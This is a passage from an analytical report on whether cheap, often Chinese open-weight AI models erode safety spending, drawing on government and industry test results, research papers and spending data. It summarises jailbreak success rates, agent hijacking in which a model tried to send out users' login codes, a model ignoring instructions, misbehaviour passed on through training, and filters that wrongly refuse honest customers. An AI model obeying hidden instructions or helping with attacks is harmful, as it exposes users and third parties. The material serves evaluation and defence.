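| DeepSeek-V3 | 37bn | 14.8tn | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 32bn | 23tn | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 22bn | 36tn | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% |

The estimates leave out later stages of training, and newer models from the same companies may well exceed the EU threshold. But a fixed threshold gets easier to stay under as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that first took three times the EU threshold would take only a third of it two years later. A follower could then sell that ability without the legal duties that applied to the first developer.

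The legal minimum applies mostly to the companies that already do the most safety work. It may stop them from cutting their testing and reporting below that level, but it does little to make the cheapest competitors spend more, so the cost difference between the two groups remains.

### How much would be enough

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value American regulators place on reducing the risk of death, roughly $10m per life saved. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American economic output per head. Spreading that amount over 20 years would justify spending about 5% of GDP each year. Using a fuller model, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if people today place no value on future generations.

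One per cent of American GDP is about $300bn. Anthropic's entire research budget, at its early 2026 rate, and everything OpenAI spent in 2025 total about $53bn, less than a fifth of that. By this standard, safety spending was far too low before cheap models arrived, and would still be too low if the leading developers doubled it.

The result depends heavily on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. The simple calculation justifies spending 5% of GDP to remove a 1% risk, but only 0.5% if the risk is 0.1% or if the money removes only a tenth of the 1% risk. Jones also asks what society should spend, and a profit-seeking developer could spend far less than that even without competition from cheap models.

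### Whether the share has fallen

No published series shows safety spending as a share of anything over several years, so nobody outside the companies can show whether cheap rivals have reduced it. The index comes closest. In its first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The leaders' grades were higher in 2026, as cheap models became much more common. But the companies graded and some of the experts have changed since the first edition, and a company can improve its grade by publishing a document that costs it very little.

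Companies' written safety commitments, by contrast, have weakened, and these changes are easier to date. OpenAI's safety team had lost its promised computing power by May 2024, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety policy in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026. OpenAI's team lost its computing power before low-cost models were a serious threat, and the companies justified the other two changes by citing rivals at the frontier. Listed companies must publish quarterly accounts, so Anthropic could start a consistent record of safety spending by adding a line for it and keeping the definition fixed.

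## Tests of low-cost models and of the safeguards added to them

Laboratory tests can show how an AI model responds to a request for help with a crime, which a company's accounts can't. Some cheap models refuse far fewer dangerous requests than the leading American ones, while others come fairly close. A buyer can restore some of the missing protection by adding filters that use modest computing power, though the filters' mistakes may cost more than running them.

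The longest series of tests comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI isn't neutral. Its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it clear evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI has since published results less favourable to American companies, which makes its work more credible, but it still chooses which models to test and what to compare them with.

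### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

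CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Lindy's assistant reads customers' email, so Lindy has a strong commercial reason to care about hijacking, but less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger write malware.

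In this comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 on 13 tests and cost 35% less on average. But CAISI's hijacking tests compared DeepSeek with frontier models, so these results don't show that GPT-5 mini was also as hard to hijack as the best American models.

The table lists CAISI's published results up to July 2026. Only the first DeepSeek evaluation and the evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 covered both harmful requests and hijacking.

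| Model and date of report | Harmful requests | Hijacked agents | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | R1-0528 answered 94% with a jailbreak; American models answered 8% | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as American frontier models | GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than V3.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No test | No test | No comparison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Not in this report | Not in this report | From 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini |
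| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Refused most malicious cyber requests; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | Public attacks never worked; tailored attacks worked sooner than on American closed models | No comparison |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK) | Attempted the cyberattack tasks | No test | No comparison |

The cost result had changed by 2026. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini because every other American model that did about as well on public tests cost much more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. Its price was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's for new input but only a fifth as high for input it had already processed, which reduces the cost of running agents because they repeatedly reread a task's history. Even so, the two models cost roughly the same for much of this work, so a company that wants to switch from Claude to a cheaper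 model doesn't have to choose a Chinese one.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's safeguards were much better than DeepSeek's had been. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests both times. No public hijacking attack worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

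GLM-5.2 complied much more often when the request didn't mention a criminal purpose. In ten tasks, CAISI asked it to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and it never refused. Security researchers do the same work legitimately, so a developer that trained its model to refuse such requests would also turn away honest customers.

These samples are small. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of ten. CAISI's search for new hijacking attacks covered only one malicious task. Small samples matter less when the gap is as large as 94% versus 8%, but they make it hard to rank GLM-5.2 precisely against competing models.

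CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' filters, but tested GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models with no added filters. This comparison is fair for a buyer who downloads a model and adds nothing, but a buyer can add filters. It also can't separate the effect of safety training from that of filters. CAISI notes that the results might differ for customers who use Z.ai's own service.

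### Weak safeguards on stronger models

Safeguards matter more as a model becomes more capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 attempted all of the offensive tasks despite its safeguards. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models in earlier tests had succeeded in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

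That gap in ability is narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the best open-weight model in June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards running. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and knows its own defences well, so the comparison with Claude needs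 an outside check.

Irregular, a security company that has also tested models for American developers, reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A company that deploys such a model with access to customers' accounts has to worry about what it might do even when no attacker is involved.

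Lindy's model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, belongs to the same family as V4 Pro. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran DeepSeek V4 for comparison, and GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI also tested V4 Pro. Its *Security Stress Test* reports that three kinds of attack defeated V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and that the model lost little of its capability when it answered. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own paid service, so any filters DeepSeek ran there didn't stop the attacks.

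### Is it the price or the country?

Most of these tests compare cheap Chinese models with expensive American ones, so they can't show whether price or country explains the difference. In January 2025, Cisco, which sells security software for AI, ran a more varied comparison in which it tried to jailbreak six models with the same 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful requests that succeeded |
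|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | China | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | US | 96% |
| GPT-4o | US | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | US | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 36% |
| o1-preview | US | 26% |

The results for DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama differ by only two requests out of 50. GPT-4o, which cost several times as much to use as R1, did only a little better. How much work each developer had put into resisting such attacks probably best explains this ranking, and neither a model's price nor its country fully determines the amount of that work.

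Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports tests of eight open-weight models, four American, three Chinese and one French. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded most often against the French model, Mistral Large 2 (93%), and least often against Google's Gemma 3 1B (26%), although a model that small has fewer dangerous capabilities to safeguard. A buyer who chose Mistral's model over the Chinese ones on safety grounds would have picked the one that did worst on this test.

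Chinese developers have also tested their own models. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 without filters as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, which is close to what Cisco found. DeepSeek rated R1 much higher with the filters it uses on its own service. Huawei and Zhejiang University then trained a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe. They told Reuters that it blocked nearly all ordinary harmful requests but only about 40% of disguised ones, and that it lost less than 1% of its performance. Their definition of harmful includes politically sensitive speech, as Chinese rules require, so their score isn't directly comparable with CAISI's.

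### Does distillation pass on safe behaviour?

A developer that wants a cheap model to be good at coding might train it on a larger model's solutions to thousands of coding problems. Hardly any of those solutions contain a refusal, so the cheap model can become good at coding without being trained on examples of what the larger model refuses to do.

The training can also weaken refusals that the smaller model had already learned. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that it obeyed rose from under 1% to about 16%. Training on Dolly, a collection of answers written by people, had a similar effect. The main cause therefore seems to be further training of almost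 any kind, rather than distillation in particular.

DeepSeek made one of its distilled models by taking Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and training it on R1's reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that the distilled model was less safe than the original Llama, though better at reasoning.

Bad behaviour can pass from one model to another even when the training examples look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made one model behave badly, had it write lists of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from a well-behaved model. The behaviour passed on only when both models started as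 copies of the same model or a very similar one, so it is a bigger concern for a developer distilling its own models than for a Chinese company copying Claude.

Distilled models do learn safe behaviour when developers deliberately include it in their training. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, including distilled versions of R1, on 1,000 carefully chosen safety examples. Average scores on four safety tests improved by 40%, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. A company that can afford to distil a model can easily afford 1,000 more examples, so the weak safeguards on many cheap models are probably due more to developers' priorities than to the cost of basic safety training. Making a model resist skilled attackers is harder and would take more than these 1,000 examples.

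Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of this applies to GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security company Graphistry suggested that the model might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't comment. If Graphistry is right, some of GLM-5.2's refusals may also have come from the American models.

### What it costs to run a filter

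A deployer that can't retrain its model can still check the model's inputs and outputs. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added filters to a Claude model and tried 10,000 jailbreaks written by AI. The filters reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

A year later Anthropic had cut the extra computing to about 1%. The newer system first checks the main model's internal calculations, which the model has to perform anyway, for warning signs, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. Only somebody who runs the model can see those calculations, so a company that hosts an open-weight model can build a similar filter, but a customer who rents access to Claude or GPT can't.

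These percentages are relative to the cost of running Claude. On a model that cost a tenth as much to run, the older system would add 237% to the computing bill and the newer one about 10%, so the older system could cancel out much of the saving from switching models.

Cheap models also make good checkers, which lowers the cost further. Suppose a deployer handles a million requests a day on DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the prices CAISI used, and with no discount for repeated input, the model costs about $5,220 a day. A checker has to read all 2,500 tokens but write only a word or two.

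| Checker | Cost per day | Added to the model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 per million tokens | $12,500 | 239% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 | $500 | 10% |
| Luna on everything, then Sol on the most suspicious 5% | $1,125 | 22% |

These are only computing costs, and a packaged guardrail may sell for much more. DeepSeek uses a similar arrangement on its own service. A keyword list flags suspicious conversations, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary low-cost model, then reviews them.

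A model can be useful as a check on itself. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that Mistral Large answered more than half of the requests that it recognised as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it recognised as harmful. A deployer could catch many of these requests by asking the same model whether each one is harmful before showing its answer.

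### How often filters are wrong

Filters sometimes miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a filter that anyone can download for free, wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless answers in Meta's own English-language test, compared with 15.2% for GPT-4 used as a checker. Llama Guard 3 also scored 0.94 out of 1, against GPT-4's 0.81, on a measure that combines the share of harmful answers a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

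Mariaccia and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that general-purpose models, when simply asked whether each request was harmful, did much better than specialised filters on a mix of harmless, borderline and harmful requests. Some of the filters caught almost none of the harmful requests phrased in plain language. Meta had tested Llama Guard on the same categories of harm it was trained to recognise, which probably explains much of the difference. A filter's score on its maker's own test may therefore be a poor guide for buyers.

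Filters meant to stop hijacking attempts often misjudge harmless requests that look suspicious. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) collected 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in such attempts. Leading filters judged only about 60% of the prompts correctly, not much better than random guessing. Determined attackers can also still defeat many filters.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a filter screens many requests. Suppose 100 of the deployer's million daily requests are harmful, and each filter in the next table catches 95 of them. The 4% false-alarm rate is Llama Guard 3's. The first version of Anthropic's filters increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, and the newer version refuses 0.05% of requests.

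| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time to review all alarms at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 40,000 | 0.2% | 1,336 hours |
| 0.38% | About 3,800 | 2.4% | 130 hours |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 16% | 20 hours |

At $30 an hour, reviewing the middle filter's alarms would cost $3,900 a day, nearly eight times as much as the computing for the Luna checker. Most deployers wouldn't pay for this and would let the filter refuse flagged requests automatically. The filter would then refuse thousands of honest customers each day to stop 95 harmful requests, many of which would have harmed people who aren't the deployer's customers. A deployer that cared only about its own profit might well switch the filter off, however little it cost to run. Making filters more accurate could therefore do more to encourage their use than making them cheaper.

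### The dispute over open weights

A company that runs an open-weight model takes on much of the safety work that the developer of a closed model would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* includes access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and rule enforcement in this work. A public debate over whether openness makes the work easier or harder arose in July 2026, when many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models.

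Dario Amodei replied on behalf of Anthropic that open-weight models can carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails are very hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw them after release. He opposes banning American companies from using open-weight models, because criminals who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. CAISI's GLM-5.2 results measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts, not how easily they can remove its refusals.

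The letter's signatories argue that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Some of the research supports this. Wang and colleagues could retrain R1's distilled versions, and Huawei could modify R1, because DeepSeek had published the weights. Outsiders can also study how a model works and build filters that use its internal calculations. Amodei accepts that openness has benefits but doesn't think it necessarily makes safeguards easier to build or helps defenders more than attackers.

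Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, and they are partly talking about different users. Lindy can add a filter to DeepSeek's model, and open weights give Lindy or the model's host more ways to do so, but a criminal who downloads the same model will leave the filter out. Openness can therefore make a careful company's product safer while making deliberate misuse harder to prevent.

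Some safeguards might still work after a criminal obtains the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing. The trained model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, and its other abilities didn't suffer, but it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Only the developer can apply this method, because the filtering has to happen before training, and a low-cost developer's customers have little reason to pay for it.

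## Spending records: which models companies buy

Weak safeguards on low-cost models matter more if companies use those models for a lot of work. Companies' purchase records for 2026 show low-cost models handling a large and growing amount of work while accounting for a small share of spending. The leading developers have mostly kept their customers.

### Cheaper models that buyers passed over in 2025

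In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied daily use and prices on the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025. On GPQA's science questions, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones. That summer, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models. Yet they handled about 20% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7m on the platform and DeepSeek's earned $76,000.

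Weaker performance explains only part of why open models get less use. In the first half of 2025, open models took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model's GPQA score, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Some popular closed models were worse and more expensive than open ones. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and on coding (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. Nagle and Yue estimate that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed model with the same price and test scores. The estimate doesn't establish a cause, and it loses statistical significance when the analysis allows test scores to affect use differently for open and closed models.

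They then calculated how much buyers could have saved. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less. If they found one, they assumed that all of the closed model's tokens moved to it. This cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose among suitable open models. They applied the median saving to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

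70.6% × $35.1bn ≈ $24.8bn

The market estimate is uncertain. It starts from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put spending at $8.6bn in the first half of the year, and assumes that spending grew fast enough to add $26.5bn in the second half. Other market estimates gave savings of up to $48bn. The calculation also assumes that the open model needs as many tokens as the closed one, and it leaves out the cost of switching. Some buyers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model instead.

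When customers save money by switching models, developers and their cloud partners lose that revenue. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the 2025 revenue from closed models came from customers who could have switched, judging by price and test scores alone.

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why these customers stayed, but can't tell how much each one matters. Buyers may value qualities that the tests don't measure, such as safety, fewer invented facts or an established supplier that they can hold liable. They may have tuned their software to one model, or worry that a foreign developer will get their data. Others may not know about better models, or may prefer a familiar brand. Some believe that an open model exposes their data even when they run it on their own servers. Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that this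 belief is incorrect, but accepted that switching is costly in the short run.

### The shift in 2026

Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026, their share was above 30% every week and peaked at 46%, according to CNBC figures that Quartz (2026) reported in July. A later count in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the share at roughly 60% in July, with an estimate of 63% for the first week of the month.

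Six of the top nine models in OpenRouter's ranking of worldwide usage for the week to 22 November were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They handled 111tn of the platform's 210tn tokens, or 53%, and the three American models handled 19tn. Models outside the top nine handled the rest, so both countries' full shares are probably higher.

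Counts by country and by openness differ because some open-weight models are American, but both show a large shift. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens he could classify in mid-2026, up from Nagle and Yue's 20% a year earlier. Tunguz notes that developers test new models heavily at launch, so some of this use may be temporary.

Closed models lost share in a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's weekly use rose 29-fold from about 7tn tokens in the year to November 2026. If closed models' share fell from 80% to 31% over the same period, their weekly token use still rose about elevenfold.

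Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, recorded a similar shift among more than 10,000 organisations. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The share stopped rising after September, when OpenAI was cutting prices, though the cuts may not have been the reason. Databricks counts only models that it hosts itself, so the figure leaves out closed models that customers reach through other providers and probably overstates how much of their work has moved to open-weight models.

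In the same data, the share of companies using a single provider fell from 64% to 28%. But Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, even for a single trial, so this share would tend to fall even if no company permanently changed its habits.

Ramp's spending data show a much smaller change. Its index tracks actual payments by more than 85,000 US businesses (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp uses payments to "model-serving platforms", which offer many models, as a rough measure of who uses open-weight and Chinese models. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for such a platform rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*), 6.1% in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). The August figure equals 3.6% of all businesses in the index.

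Ramp points out that these platforms also sell closed models, so the true share of companies using open-weight models may be lower. It may also be higher, because the measure misses companies that run open-weight models on their own servers or rent them from a general cloud company.

### Why 60% and 6% can both be right

OpenRouter's figures count tokens, while Ramp's count companies. Suppose that 94 of 100 companies each buy 10m tokens a month from leading developers at $2 per million. The other six each buy 400m a month through a marketplace, 60% of them from cheap models at $0.25 per million and the rest from leading developers at $2. The cheap models' share depends on what the record counts.

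| What the record counts (invented example) | Cheap models' share |
|---|---|
| Companies that use them | 6% |
| Tokens bought through the marketplace | 60% |
| Tokens bought by all 100 companies | 43% |
| Dollars spent by all 100 companies | 9% |

In Ramp's June data, businesses that paid for model-serving platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business. OpenRouter's users are also unusually ready to switch models, because the platform is designed to make switching easy. At the average price ratio that Nagle and Yue found in 2025, cheaper models with 60% of the tokens would earn only about 19% of the revenue.

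OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that the platform's own revenue was running at $140m a year in July 2026. If it still charged the 5.5% markup that Nagle and Yue reported, customers were spending about $2.5bn a year through it. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0bn in the third quarter.

### What individual companies report

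Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant used in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb says that American models still do the vast majority of its AI work. The delivery company DoorDash said it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that replacing one of them could take six months.

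Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so a record of payments to developers would miss their use of Chinese models. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concludes that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees want less reliance on these models, so they have a reason to stress how far the models have spread, but the figures come from the companies.

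Other companies have built products on Chinese models. Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi to build Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into a model that now does document review Claude used to do, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Harvey says that Tenet, the model it built on Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Anthropic tells investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus. Both companies have an interest in what they claim, and neither claim settles how much of Harvey's work has moved.

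Lindy's chief executive says switching to DeepSeek saves the company millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The claim is plausible because Lindy used to spend more on Claude than on its staff, but the company hasn't published accounts that would confirm it.

### Splitting work between models

Many companies now send hard tasks to a frontier model and routine ones to a cheap model. Software called a router can choose the model for each request. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) describes a boom in routing that could reduce use of the most expensive models. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8bn, and Meta is reportedly developing a rival.

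Companies could save a lot by using cheaper models. On Databricks' coding test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 89.1% of the tasks, but the average task cost $0.05 with Luna and $1.62 with Opus. Both are closed American models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) claims that companies that split their work between models cut the cost of running them by 60% to 90% for most of that work.

Suppose a company pays a frontier developer $1 for each of 100,000 tasks, then moves the easier 80% of them to a model that costs $0.10 per task. The company's bill falls from $100,000 to $28,000, and the frontier developer's revenue from the company falls to $20,000. The number of hard tasks would have to grow fivefold to bring that revenue back to $100,000.

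Ramp found that 96.4% of businesses that paid for model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Median AI spending among the platform users rose 21% between May and June. Ramp concludes that cheap models may let these businesses do more with AI rather than spend less on it.

The effect on safety also depends on which tasks move to cheaper models. In Tsoy's economic model, a developer's investment in safety depends mostly on its customers' combined accident costs, so losing low-risk work would reduce that investment only a little. The *Fortune* commentary recommends keeping high-stakes and regulated work on frontier models. But Harvey and Thomson Reuters have moved legal work, where a mistake can be expensive, and Airbnb's assistant deals with the public. These companies seem to have chosen tasks that a cheap model could do well, whether or not an error would be costly.

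### The revenue that pays for safety work

There is little sign so far that open-weight models have reduced payments to the leading developers. Among businesses that use Ramp, the share paying Anthropic rose from 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October, and the share paying OpenAI rose from 39.7% to 40.6%. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that four of the two companies' expensive model lines (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%.

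The leading developers' own cheaper models may be putting more pressure on their revenue. Ramp attributes most of the summer's growth in tokens to mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and some businesses have made cheaper models the default for all staff. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by September, then by another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. At that rate, their spending at Anthropic would grow by about 6% a year, far below the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's total revenue over the year to the third quarter. One month is too short to establish a trend, and Ramp covers only some American businesses.

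Revenue also depends on very few buyers. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. If those businesses cut their spending by a quarter and everyone else's stayed the same, revenue would fall by 20%. Most of these big spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. They probably have engineers who can set up a router or test a new model, so revenue could move faster than one would expect from the small number of businesses that use model-serving platforms.

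Little of the money that leaves the leading developers reaches the companies that train the cheap models. DeepSeek had revenue of 475m yuan (about $71m) in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report in The Information that Nolan cites. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3bn in the first six months. DeepSeek's gross margin on paid access to its models was 83%, so its low prices more than covered the cost of running them, but the company lost 715m yuan overall. If it had spent a tenth of its revenue on safety, it would have spent only about $7m. Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting Kimi K3, to collect more of the money its models generate.

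### Why the records can't isolate safety

A spending record shows which model a company bought, how much it used and what it paid, but not why it chose that model. Nagle and Yue could adjust for price and test scores, but the remaining preference for closed models could come from safety, habit, brand, legal protection or another of the explanations they propose. For example, a company that keeps paying for Claude may trust its safeguards or prefer the way it writes code.

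The move to cheap models is just as hard to interpret. Two DeepSeek models led OpenRouter's ranking in November, although CAISI and FAR.AI had found weak safeguards in several earlier DeepSeek models. Developers evidently still used the company's models, but some may have added their own filters, others may have used the models only for tasks where a failure would do little harm, and many may never have seen the findings.

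Researchers could also study how buyers react to safety news. For example, they could use OpenRouter's daily figures for each model to compare DeepSeek's use with that of similarly priced models before and after CAISI's critical report in September 2025. A drop relative to those models would suggest that some buyers had responded to the report, although they might have been worried about relying on a company the US government had just criticised rather than about DeepSeek's safeguards.

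## Surveys and purchasing rules: what buyers ask for

In surveys, many buyers say they worry about security. The questions specialists advise them to ask suppliers suggest that they mostly mean the security of their data, and much less often how the model behaves.

### Data security, legal compliance and safe behaviour

Surveys often merge three concerns. Data security is about who can read or steal what a company sends to a model. Legal compliance is about whether privacy law, the model's licence and industry rules allow the company's use of the model. Behavioural safety is about whether the model does harmful things, such as helping a criminal, obeying instructions hidden in an email or giving a customer dangerous advice.

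Fixing one problem can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Suppose a company stops using DeepSeek's own service in China and runs the same model on its own servers. Its data is now safer, and it can probably comply with privacy law more easily. But the model itself is just as likely to comply with a request for help with a cyberattack, and the company no longer has the filters that DeepSeek runs on its service.

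Concerns about hidden instructions and data leaks overlap when a model works as an agent, because an assistant that obeys a hidden instruction to forward login codes also leaks data.

### What buyers say in surveys

The 2025 survey for McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, run with two foundations, covered more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. Of the respondents, 56% cited concerns about security and compliance with open-source AI, yet more than three-quarters expected to use more of it. The 56% figure combines two of the three concerns and doesn't separate out the third. Those respondents may have been thinking only of leaked data and privacy law, in which case they wouldn't necessarily pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger write malware. The survey also came before most of the 2026 shift to open-weight models.

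Surveys about open-source software in general find motives besides price. In the Linux Foundation's *The State of Open Source Software in 2025*, 84% of respondents said open-source software lowered the cost of owning software, 84% said it made them less dependent on one vendor, and 78% said it improved security. For the Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report*, 715 users gave their reasons for choosing open-source software. Just over 55% named avoiding dependence on one vendor, according to SecurityBrief UK, and the share was 63% in the UK and EU. If buyers of AI models feel the same way, the leading developers can't win all of them back by cutting prices.

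Open-source software's reputation for security may not carry over to open-weight models. Programmers can check source code for flaws, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that researchers can't yet read well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

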